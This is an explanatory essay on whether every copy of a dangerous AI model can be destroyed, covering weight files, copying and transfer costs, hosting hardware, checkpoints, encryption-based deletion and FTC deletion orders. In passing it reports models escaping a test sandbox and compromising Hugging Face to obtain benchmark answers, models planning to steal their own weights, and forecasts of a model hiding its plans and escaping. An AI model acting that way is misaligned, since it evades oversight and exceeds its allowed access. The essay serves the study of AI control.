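# Destroying every copy of a dangerous AI model: when it is feasible and how model size decides

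## What it would mean to destroy a dangerous model

To exterminate an AI model is to destroy every copy of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that nobody can run it again without remaking it. Suppression, a less drastic response to a dangerous model, makes the model harder to obtain or run while some copies survive. A recall is an attempt by a developer or an authority to withdraw a model that other people already have. It can easily end in suppression rather than extermination, because a model is a set of files that people can duplicate, hide and open on other machines, and nobody keeps a full list of who saved a copy.

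### Weights, instances and who holds the files

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of what that money buys ends up in the weights, and RAND, a US research organisation, treats them as the core of a model's capabilities in its work on protecting models from theft. Anyone who has the weights and the accompanying code can run the model.

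*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts the weights as part of the model, partly because they usually stay fixed after training. It excludes things like the databases that a finished product uses. Under this definition, ChatGPT is a system and GPT-5 is a model inside it. If OpenAI shut down ChatGPT, it would still have GPT-5 on its disks and could use it in another product.

Inference is running a trained model to get output. Someone loads the weights into the memory of a machine with suitable chips and starts the code, creating an instance that answers prompts until somebody stops it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out a taxonomy by the philosopher David Chalmers that distinguishes the model from its physical instances, each of them a particular piece of hardware running the model over some period. A conversation changes the instance but not the model. A service can also switch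 from a standard model to a reasoning model during a conversation, so "the AI I was talking to" may not refer to any single file. Stopping an instance leaves the weights on disk intact. Developers can also put the same weights on many machines, and, as *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) points out, ending one instance need not end them all.

Who holds the files depends on how the developer released the model. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay with the developer and its hosting partners, and users reach the model over a network. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The host of a closed model can change it or cut it off for everybody at once. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer has no central way to see who is using, altering or sharing it, and *Frontier Open-Weight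 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such a model "impossible to retract". Sites that host models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take down their own copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates that as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but not to a motivated person who kept the download or finds it on another site. Downloaders also create variants with their own weights by training the model further or merging it with others.

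A closed model can end up in the same position if someone steals or leaks its weights. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed, but a careful thief would be unlikely to reveal one.

### What could make a model dangerous enough

A model may be dangerous because of what people can do with it. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Those safeguards work as long as the developer runs the model, but a person who has the weights can train the refusals away, so stray copies matter much more for such a model than for a harmless one.

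A model may also be dangerous because of what it does on its own. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had broken out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face's production systems in search of the answers to a benchmark. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, though they were improving in some of them.

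Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, uses a broader definition. He counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a system that can, or if somebody could modify it to do either. Under the last condition, a model that behaves well today would qualify if a few weeks of further training could turn it into a weapon, and few developers would agree to delete a working product for that reason. The condition is hard to drop, though, because weights that someone can easily retrain into a dangerous model carry that model's risk.

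### Switching it off

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that shutting off an AI at a single site is probably trivial, because somebody can unplug a cable, but that doing the same globally is almost impossible. His assessment supports, for single sites only, the common view that there is little need to worry because people can always turn a machine off. President Trump expressed that view in 2026 when he said that we "always have something to stop them", as quoted in Scribner (2026), *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

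Anthropic quickly shut down two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using them. The order apparently came because officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

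*Can we just pull the plug?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against the common view that people could just switch off a dangerous AI. It notes that the most powerful models run in corporate data centres, so switching off a phone does not stop them, and that companies are reluctant to shut down a source of revenue. Companies have also dismissed each warning from tests in which models planned to steal their own weights, saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test too contrived. The page adds that a future model smarter than people would have reason to hide its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, its code might be running in a rogue state's data centre or, in some smaller version, on stolen computers.

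The point about revenue looks weaker after June 2026, when Anthropic cut off a commercial product with a very large user base on the day it was ordered to. But it took a government order, and Anthropic complied under protest, calling the flaw narrow and the order a misunderstanding. Vermeer thinks a local switch would be easy to build but that companies have little incentive to use one, because a shutdown puts them at a disadvantage to their competitors. The point about escape is a forecast that depends on autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to new machines and starts running there without human help. The Hugging Face incident is relevant to one part of that forecast, how soon the operators would know. OpenAI has since overhauled its monitoring and, Scribner reports, says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is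 somewhat reassuring about future incidents of the same kind, but it also suggests that the earlier system gave no such warning.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise the more general doubt that any shutdown switch has some chance of failing, and small chances add up over a long enough period. If a switch worked 99 times in 100, and the failures were independent, it would more likely than not have failed at least once by the 69th use.

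### Four goals

Suppose that the switch works every time. The weights are still on the disk. Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July, 19 days after it had disabled them, once the government had lifted its controls, as the company announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). "Getting rid of" a model can mean any of four things, each harder than the one before:

1. Every running instance has stopped.
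2. Every known copy of the weights is gone, including backups and checkpoints (versions that the developer saved at various points in training).
3. No copy exists anywhere.
4. Nobody can remake the model.

The June suspension did not fully meet even the first goal, because it covered customers' access and not whatever Anthropic was running internally. Proposed law also aims at the first goal. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill still in committee in the US House of Representatives in September, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut down their systems, according to Congressman Lieu's office. It would also require them to preserve forensic records, including model weights, after an incident. Investigators have good reasons to want those records, but a rule that preserves the weights stops short of the second goal by design.

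In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström imagines that Anthropic finds extremely dangerous and previously unknown abilities in one of its models, such as the ability to build biological weapons. He says the company must be able to shut the model down quickly. Even after a shutdown, if the company keeps the weights, an outsider could steal them, or the model itself or a related one could smuggle them out. Häggström concludes that in a severe enough case, keeping the weights could be unacceptably reckless.

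Deleting them may not be enough either, because hidden copies may exist, meaning copies whose existence or location is unknown to the people trying to destroy the model. Suppose a company shuts down every server running a dangerous model, then wipes the weights, backups and checkpoints in its records. A contractor had earlier copied a late checkpoint to a portable drive to finish some work at home, and forgot about it. The company has met the first two goals and believes the model no longer exists, but whoever finds the drive can load the file and run it. The AI expert Lance Elliot similarly told Fortune (2023) that deleting a model trained on unlawfully collected data settles little, because other digital copies are likely to exist.

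The third goal, extermination proper, is harder to verify than the first two. A developer can check that its servers have stopped and its disks are empty, but it cannot inspect every drive in the world, so it could destroy every copy without ever knowing it had. Barnett considers the problem between states, where it is worse because a government that had honestly deleted every copy might have no way to prove this to a rival. He calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

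The fourth goal concerns knowledge and equipment more than files. Training a model a second time needs the data, the methods and a great deal of computing power, but the computing power needed for any given level of ability keeps falling, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. A training run that now needs 10,000 chips, the low end of what he thinks a frontier model may require, would need about 41 after five years at the slow rate, or about three after two years at the fast rate. The true rate could lie anywhere between, and the range is too wide to plan on either end.

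Distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", is a cheaper way to recreate a destroyed model's abilities. Researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People who had saved a model's outputs before its destruction could still train a student on them afterwards. The student would be an imitation with different weights and probably some gaps, but it might still have the dangerous ability. A rival may also develop that ability independently. The same report estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. Destroying every copy of a model may therefore only delay the ability's return, and the length of the delay depends on how far ahead of everyone else the model was.

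### The argument from copying

The case against extermination is short enough to set out in full:

1. A model is a file, or a set of files.
2. Files copy cheaply and exactly.
3. One surviving copy is enough to restore the model.
4. So extermination requires a model that could not be copied.
5. Only very large models might meet that requirement.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. If anything, they understate the problem, because a model already has many copies before release. Barnett observes that developers typically train a frontier model as many instances on different hardware and save numerous checkpoints.

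Step 3 is true of the file, but it is less simple for the running model, because whoever has the surviving copy also needs the code and enough chips of the right kind. A copy its holder can't run does no harm yet, but it may do harm later if that person finds a bigger machine or chips improve.

Step 4 does not follow as it stands. The first three steps support a weaker conclusion, that a model can be exterminated only if every copy is still within reach of the people destroying it. That depends on what has happened to the file, and size matters at this step only because it can make copying less likely. A laboratory could exterminate a small model it trained last week on an isolated machine if nobody had copied it, even though copying it would take minutes. If a developer posted a gigantic model for download a year ago, the copies probably can't all be recovered, however long each download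 took.

Step 5 then depends on whether "very large" describes the model's file or the machine needed to run it. A large file takes longer to move and is harder to move unnoticed. If the model needs a large machine, a thief may have the whole file but no machine that can run it. The two need not go together, and Barnett gives reason to doubt that either is much of an obstacle at present. He puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte and expects a frontier model to run on a cluster of only a few chips.

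## How a model's size affects copying and running it

The claim that some models are too large to be copied can therefore mean that the file is too large to store or transfer, or that the model is too large to run on the hardware available to whoever copies it. The first depends on disks and network links, and the second depends on how much memory AI chips have and who owns enough of them.

### Moving and storing the file

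The weights are a list of numbers, which engineers also call parameters, and the size of the file follows from the length of the list:

*size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter*

Two bytes per parameter was long the usual format for language models, but many developers now release weights at one byte or half a byte. A model with a trillion parameters therefore takes up 2 terabytes (TB), 1 TB or half a terabyte. The time needed to send it is:

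*seconds = size in bits ÷ bandwidth in bits per second*

A byte is eight bits, so 1 TB is 8 trillion bits. Sending 1 TB over a 100 Mbit/s line, an ordinary speed for home broadband, takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. Data centres commonly have links of 10 Gbit/s or more, at least a hundred times as fast. The times below assume that the link runs at full speed throughout, which real links rarely do.

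| Model | File | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s | Storage at $200 per TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | 4 GB | 5 minutes | 3 seconds | under $1 |
| Open-weight language model | 1 TB | 22 hours | 13 minutes | $200 |
| Hypothetical larger model | 10 TB | 9 days | 2 hours | $2,000 |

The $200 per terabyte is an assumption, because prices vary with the type of drive and from month to month. Even at ten times that price, storing the 10 TB model would cost $20,000, which is very little compared with the cost of training it.

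People do download files of this size. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Kimi announcement calls the first open model in the 3-trillion class. The files on Hugging Face came to about 1.56 TB, according to *The biggest benefit of open-sourcing Kimi K3 is not that you can download it* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet ifanr. They would take about 35 hours to download over the home line in the table. Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot says everyone can use Kimi K3, but the cheapest ticket is 2 million*, reports that several hosting companies outside China, including Fireworks, Together AI and DigitalOcean, were ready to serve the model on the day the weights went up, so several companies had copies within a day.

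The French company Mistral did much the same with Large 4, a model of one trillion parameters. It planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before publishing the weights, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. The weights were on Hugging Face by 29 October, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The public had no copy during the testing weeks because Mistral had not posted one, not because of the file's size.

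*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026), a forecast on the forum LessWrong, projects that the largest models will grow to 240 trillion parameters in 2028 and 1.4 quadrillion in 2031. At one byte per parameter, the 2031 model would take three and a half years to send over the home line, which rules out casual downloading. Over the 10 Gbit/s link it would take 13 days, and the disks would cost $280,000 at the assumed price. A company or a government could manage that easily, so even this model's size would not keep it in one place. The forecast leaves out any improvement in networks before 2031.

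A slow transfer helps a developer that still holds every copy, because security staff have more time to notice a transfer that takes nine days than one that takes five minutes. Once someone else has a copy, slow transfers only delay further copying.

### Storing each weight with fewer bits

Quantisation shrinks a model's file by storing each weight with fewer bits. *LLM Inference Unveiled* (2024), a survey of ways to run language models, describes it as converting the original, more precise numbers into integers or another small set of values. Four bits can distinguish 16 values. If the weights in one part of a model lie between −0.8 and 0.7, 16 values spaced 0.1 apart cover the range, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, an error of 0.034. Eight bits allow 256 values over the same range, which cuts the largest possible rounding error from 0.05 to about 0.003.

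Billions of small rounding errors can make a model worse. The survey says that some loss of precision is inherent, but that a careful method can compress a model a good deal with very little effect on its accuracy. But *Foundations of Large Language Model Compression* (2024) reported that the methods of the time still reduced accuracy considerably at the lowest bit depths. Accuracy also depends heavily on when the rounding happens. A developer can round the weights after training, which is simple, or build the rounding into training so that the model adapts to it.

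By 2026 Moonshot, a leading developer, was releasing the official files for its Kimi K3 model in a four-bit format. This fits 2.8 trillion parameters into 1.56 TB, instead of the 5.6 TB they would need at two bytes each. Someone who runs K3 at four bits is running the model as Moonshot released it. No similarly easy saving remains, because halving the files again would leave most weights with two bits, or four possible values.

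Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights can be compressed much further for storage than for running the model. Any estimate of transfer time based on a model's size when running is therefore an upper limit, which further weakens the argument that large models are hard to copy because of their file size.

A heavily quantised copy might lose some of the ability that made the original dangerous, particularly if the danger came from the hardest tasks it could do. It would be rash to count on that, because the loss varies with the method and the task, and anyone who wants the full-quality version can keep the larger file.

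### The memory needed to run it

To run at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in the fast memory attached to the chips, where the processor can read all the relevant ones for every word or piece of a word it produces. The smallest number of chips is therefore the size of the weights divided by the memory of one chip, rounded up. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB. For a model of one trillion parameters the sums come out like this:

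| Bits per weight | Size of weights | Chips of 80 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 25 |
| 8 | 1 TB | 13 |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 7 |

A model with 27 billion parameters stored at four bits per parameter needs 13.5 GB, which fits on a single consumer graphics card. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes using a model of that size on a laptop.

These counts leave out working memory, which mostly holds intermediate results for the text so far. In his estimates for commercial services, Nesov allots only half of all memory to the weights, which would double the figures in the table. A company serving thousands of people at once needs the extra memory, but one person with short prompts needs much less. Someone with little money can also keep part of the weights in ordinary computer memory, though the model will run far more slowly.

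Published figures for recent models are easy to misread because most of the large ones are "mixture-of-experts" models. These contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and selects 16 at a time, plus some shared ones, so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at any step. This reduces the arithmetic by a factor of about 27 but doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next piece of text may use different experts and all of them have to be ready. The total parameter count is therefore the relevant figure for copying and hosting.

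Published requirements fit this arithmetic fairly well. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters. NVIDIA's instructions for running it, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, say that the eight-bit version works on one server with eight H200 chips. The weights fill about 60 per cent of that server's memory, which is about 1.1 TB. Kimi K3's weights would fit on 20 chips of 80 GB, but Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators in order to provide a fast service with many users and very long documents. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, likewise says that the model needs serious hardware to deploy at scale. A smaller cluster could presumably still run it, but more slowly, for fewer users and with shorter documents. The headline of Zhang's article puts the minimum cost of running K3 at 2 million, presumably in yuan, which would be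 a little under $300,000. A medium-sized company could spend that, but few private individuals would.

### Why training needs so many more chips

Mistral says it trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200 chips, 375 times the eight needed to run one copy. Training Large 4 took about two months on 4,000 newer chips. Frontier developers use more chips, and Barnett gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000.

The gap exists because memory sets the minimum hardware for running a model, while training requires a huge, fixed amount of arithmetic that developers want finished within months. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at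 16-bit precision, and a large training run might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would need almost 8,000 years to do 10²⁶ operations, and 25,000 chips would need a little under four months.

A person who obtains the finished weights does not need to train the model. A government that can detect a cluster of 25,000 chips may have a good chance of stopping a dangerous model from being trained in secret, but that ability is little help against a copy that needs only a single server. Falling training costs are also making it less effective against secret training.

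Training compute is no guide to the size of the file, though people often use "big" for both. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text:

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

where C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. A developer can spend 10²⁶ operations on 400 billion active parameters and about 42 trillion tokens, or on 100 billion active parameters and four times as much text. Inactive experts add to the file and barely change C. Later training can also make a model more capable without making the file any bigger, because it changes the values of the weights and not how many there are. Kaplan's data include three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, that were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of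 training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, a difference that came largely from the reinforcement learning that followed.

### How large the largest models are

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading models, so nobody outside the companies knows how large the strongest closed models are. They usually keep training compute secret too. ITHome's *Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models were trained with under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in revealing even as much as Kaplan did.

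Open-weight models give a partial guide to the size of closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed models, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. If a model with 2.8 trillion parameters can come that close, a frontier closed model doesn't need to be vastly larger. It might still be larger, since American developers have more chips to run it on.

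Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion parameters. He starts from a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the first stage of training and assumes that 120 tokens per active parameter is the best use of them. Replacing D with 120N in the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 720N², so N, the number of active parameters, is about 1.3 trillion. He then assumes that one parameter in eight is active, which gives a total of about 10 trillion.

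Each of those inputs is uncertain, and Kaplan's disclosure led Nesov to revise some of them within a day. In a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he lowered his guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models from 650 billion active parameters to about 450 billion, and for their training from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. He also halved the ratio of tokens to parameters. He noted that the disclosure covered only "most" of the Claude models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and he suggested 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for Fable 5. With that figure and the new ratio, the same calculation gives about 7 trillion parameters in total.

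A commenter on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, also guesses that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, and that an OpenAI model code-named Spud has 6 to 7 trillion. This is weak confirmation because the commenter infers the sizes from the memory of the machines that the companies probably use, and Nesov's forecast relies on the same hardware figures. Still, copying a model with 10 trillion parameters is not much harder than copying one with 3 trillion. At one byte per parameter, the hypothetical 10 TB model in the first table is near the top of the current guesses, and a data centre could send it in an afternoon.

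### Could its hosts be found and cut off?

The case that large models are easier to eliminate therefore depends mostly on the hardware needed to run them. Optimists argue that a truly dangerous model will need many chips close together. Spreading it over computers around the internet would be too slow, because its parts have to exchange large intermediate results at every step. Clusters with fast enough internal connections are expensive, draw a lot of power and have known owners. If a rogue copy does harm, investigators can trace its traffic to particular racks, identify the model, and have every other data centre refuse to run it. Stray copies of the model's files would still exist, but no suitable hardware would be available to run them.

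A hobbyist with a copy of Kimi K3 is not a serious worry today. ifanr calculates that holding the model would take at least 25 Mac mini computers with 64 GB of memory each. It adds that these would still not work like one big machine, because the links between them are much too slow for experts that have to be available all the time. According to Barnett, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance.

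The fewer chips a dangerous model needs, the more places could run it and the harder it is to list them all. If it needed several thousand, only a limited number of buildings could host it, and keeping a list of them would be feasible. At a hundred chips the list would be long, and ten chips would fit in a back room of almost any office. A one-trillion-parameter model needs between 7 and 13 chips of 80 GB, not counting working memory, and Kimi K3 needs about 20. A 10-trillion-parameter model would need 125 of them at one byte per weight, or 63 at four bits. Barnett's figure of "only a few" chips is too low for a model of that size, but this does not affect his conclusion that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster, meaning a group of AI chips that no authority tracks or inspects.

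Newer equipment also packs those chips more tightly. A single rack of Nvidia's GB200 system holds about 14 TB of memory, more than enough for the 10-trillion-parameter model. The rack draws around 140 kilowatts, roughly the average use of a hundred American homes, so it would stand out in a garage but not in a data centre. Nesov estimates that OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has 800,000 processor dies, which would fill more than 5,500 racks of 144 dies each. An authority could know that site's address, owner and electricity bill without knowing what any one rack was running. Finding out would require inspecting what the chips compute, which is far more intrusive than counting data centres.

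Models will probably grow, but so will the machines that run them. Nesov's forecast assumes that developers choose a model size that fits into a few tightly connected systems, since a model spread over more of them answers too slowly to sell. He forecasts a 240-trillion-parameter model in 2028, 24 times the size of today's largest, which would take up 120 TB at four bits per parameter. He expects racks to have 110 TB of memory each by then, so two of them would hold it. If he is even roughly right, the best models will remain too large for ordinary offices for some time, but they won't need a whole data centre.

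A large model can also be used to make smaller ones. When DeepSeek released the 671-billion-parameter R1, it also published distilled versions with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. ifanr says that most people who boasted of running R1 at home were running one of those. Moonshot offered no small versions of K3, but other people can make them. A small version will be weaker, but it may keep enough of a particular skill to be dangerous.

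Size therefore doesn't prevent people from copying the files of any existing model, and probably won't for any model that will exist within five years. For a few years after a very large model appears, however, its size limits who can run a stray copy. A government with the cooperation of the main data centres could use that limit to keep the number of hosts down. This would suppress the model without destroying it, because the files would survive until cheaper chips let more people run them.

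## Deletion when one developer holds every copy

A developer has the best chance of destroying every copy of a model before anyone outside the company has the weights. File size matters little at that stage because nobody has to track down copies across the internet. But the company still has to know where its own copies are, be able to erase them reliably, and be willing to do so.

### Where the copies are

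The copies in chip memory are the most numerous and the easiest to destroy. Every instance that serves users holds the weights there, so a company running a model on 1,000 racks may have 1,000 such copies, and cutting the power wipes them all. But servers have to reload the weights after a restart, and fetching 10 TB over a network takes time, so operators tend to keep more copies on disks in the same building, and those survive a power cut.

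Training also produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. Hardware fails often in a run on thousands of chips, and without checkpoints the developer would have to start again each time. Saving one every six hours for four months produces about 480. Each is bigger than the finished model because it also holds data needed to resume training. A common setup takes 14 bytes per parameter, or 140 TB for a model with 10 trillion parameters, so keeping all 480 would require more than $13 million worth of disks at the $200 per terabyte assumed earlier. Developers have good reason to discard most of them, but they keep some for research or in case a later stage of training goes wrong.

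A checkpoint saved late in training is nearly as good as the finished model. Someone who finds one from 95 per cent of the way through a run needs only the last 5 per cent of the computing to finish it. A version from before the final rounds of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and work through problems, can also save the finder most of the cost of training.

Backups make deletion harder because companies create them so that a file survives when one copy is deleted. Storage systems copy data to a second site automatically, and careful companies also keep copies offline, where neither an intruder nor a deletion script can reach them. An engineer who has deleted the main file may have to wait weeks for old backups to expire, or send someone to find a backup tape.

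Some copies sit in buildings that the developer doesn't own. Amazon and Google, for example, sell access to Claude through their own cloud services. A contract can require such a partner to delete the weights, but the developer then depends on the partner's records to confirm the deletion. Outside testers are less of a problem. Anthropic says its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Testers can do this over a network without holding the weights, though a government agency that wants to test a model on secret material may insist on running it on its own machines.

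Employees may have copies too. Siddiqui (2026) writes in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* that the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered foreign nationals even if they worked for Anthropic. A company can cut off an employee's access in minutes, but doing so doesn't show what the employee had already saved.

Variants make it hard to decide which models to include on the list of copies to destroy. A version that the developer quantised to make it cheaper to run is the same model for this purpose, and a version with a few days of extra training is close enough to count. A small model distilled from the original is a harder case. Developers also train new models on the output of older ones, so a company's current product may descend from the model it wants to destroy. A rule that covers every descendant could eliminate the whole product line, while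 a looser rule could leave the dangerous ability in a surviving variant.

### Erasing them

Ordinary deletion removes a file's entry from the disk's index but leaves the data in place, where recovery software can often read it until something else takes the space. On a magnetic hard drive, a program can prevent this by writing zeros or random numbers over the file, which takes about 14 hours for 10 TB at 200 megabytes a second. Overwriting is less reliable on solid-state drives, whose controllers spread writes around to even out wear, so the zeros may go to fresh memory cells while the old ones still hold the weights. Most solid-state drives have a built-in command that erases everything, which works if the manufacturer implemented it properly.

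Shredding or melting works on any type of drive, but someone must have physical access to it. In a shared cloud, one customer's file may be split across many drives that also hold other customers' data, and the drives' owner won't readily shred them. Häggström, who wants developers to be able to stop a dangerous model at once, writes vividly that their data centres ought to have sprinklers filled with gasoline. Such a fire would not destroy a backup tape in another city.

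Encryption gives a developer a way to destroy copies it can't find:

1. Before training starts, a tamper-resistant device generates a random key of 256 bits and keeps it inside.
2. Software encrypts every checkpoint and every finished file before writing it to disk.
3. When a server needs to run the model, the device authorises it to decrypt the weights into its memory.
4. To destroy the model, the developer stops every instance and has the device erase the key.

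The encryption key is 32 bytes long, so erasing it takes an instant however large the model is. Every encrypted copy then becomes useless, including forgotten backups and files that a thief took without the key. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many to try, so the copies stay useless as long as nobody breaks the cipher.

The method fails if anyone made a plaintext (unencrypted) copy earlier. Chips do their arithmetic on decrypted weights, so plaintext exists wherever the model runs, and someone who controls the server may be able to save it. Some recent AI chips make this harder because they can shield their memory from the server's operators. The contractor in the earlier example, who took a checkpoint home on a portable drive, would have needed a plaintext copy to work on it there, and erasing the key would not have affected that copy.

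A company will keep a spare encryption key in case one device breaks, and deleting the model then means destroying the spare too. A key fits on a slip of paper, so it is far easier to hide than a terabyte of weights. But a company can confine its keys to two or three guarded devices that never release them, which it can't do with the weights of a product running on thousands of servers. A developer that encrypts from the first checkpoint and keeps tight control of its servers can probably delete a model completely, though it would have trouble proving this to anyone else.

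### Orders to delete models

US regulators have been ordering companies to delete models since 2019, mostly because of misused data. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to a case against Cambridge Analytica. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, accused the firm of harvesting Facebook users' data to train algorithms for targeting advertisements. Three later settlements show what such an order involves.

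| Company | What the FTC alleged | Models to delete | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | It trained face recognition on customers' photos and misled them about it | Any built wholly or partly from users' biometric data | 90 days |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, 2022 | They collected data from children as young as eight without parents' permission | Any built wholly or partly from the children's data | 90 days |
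| Rite Aid, 2024 | Its face recognition wrongly flagged customers as criminals | Any derived wholly or partly from the customers' images | 45 days |

Each company had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Everalbum's terms, in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, also let the regulator inspect records and interview employees, but did not require anyone from outside to examine the company's disks. Everalbum could keep a model as evidence if another law or a pending lawsuit required it, but had to tell the FTC why and confirm the deletion within 30 days of the obligation ending. Everalbum, which later renamed itself Paravision, covers the deletion in one sentence of its compliance report, stating that it submitted the required confirmations on time. It adds that it did not train the technology it now sells on data from its old photo app.

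The FTC's settlement in the Kurbo case imposed a $1.5 million penalty in addition to requiring deletion. A newsletter from the law firm Wiley, *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), calls the deletion requirement far-reaching.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) also gave Rite Aid 60 days to identify every third party that had received the images or any model derived from them. Rite Aid had to instruct each one to delete the material, demand written confirmation, and forward the replies to the FTC. These requirements did not cover government bodies, and copies could survive if a recipient ignored the instruction or had already passed the files on. In a 2023 case against the camera maker Ring, the FTC excused the company from deleting models where deletion was "technically infeasible", as Wilf-Townsend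 notes.

Sworn statements suit these cases because the main aim is to stop a company from profiting from data it should not have used. A stray copy on an old drive earns the company nothing, and an executive who lies about the deletion risks prosecution. But if a model could help someone build a weapon, one stray copy would defeat the purpose of deleting the rest, and an executive could honestly swear that every copy was gone without knowing that one remained.

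Supporters of the remedy argue that deleting only the data leaves much of the harm in place. Anasse Bari, a computer scientist at New York University, said in *A.I.'s un-learning problem* (Pastis, 2023) that the only way to remove data from a trained system is to retrain it from scratch. Researchers can also extract training data from a model, and a Google team extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT. The owner of a model trained on private data may also be able to infer the health or sexual orientation of people whose records were never in the data.

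Supporters' other main argument is that deletion deters violations. Companies usually want data to build something with it, so a company that loses the data but keeps the model still has much of what it wanted. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, made this complaint in 2019 when the agency fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube but let it keep the algorithm improved with that data. Fines could in theory be large enough to deter companies, but regulators struggle to put a price on lost privacy, and they don't need to when they order a model deleted.

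Wilf-Townsend accepts most of this and thinks the orders so far were plausibly reasonable, since those companies had built fairly specialised models largely from the unlawful data. He objects to what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a developer must delete the whole model if any of the data used to train it was unlawful. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009 per cent of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If using Shakespeare's works had been unlawful, the rule would have required OpenAI to destroy GPT-4, although the model would have written code and translated documents about as well without them.

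Officials defend deletion as a form of disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer gives up the profits of a wrong. But courts normally limit disgorgement to the profit the wrong produced, and deletion has no such limit. Wilf-Townsend worries that private plaintiffs will use the threat of deletion as leverage, because a company facing the loss of its main asset may settle even a small claim for a large sum. The *New York Times*, for instance, has asked a court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. Wilf-Townsend wants courts to consider how culpable the developer was, how deletion would affect each side and the public, and whether a narrower remedy would do.

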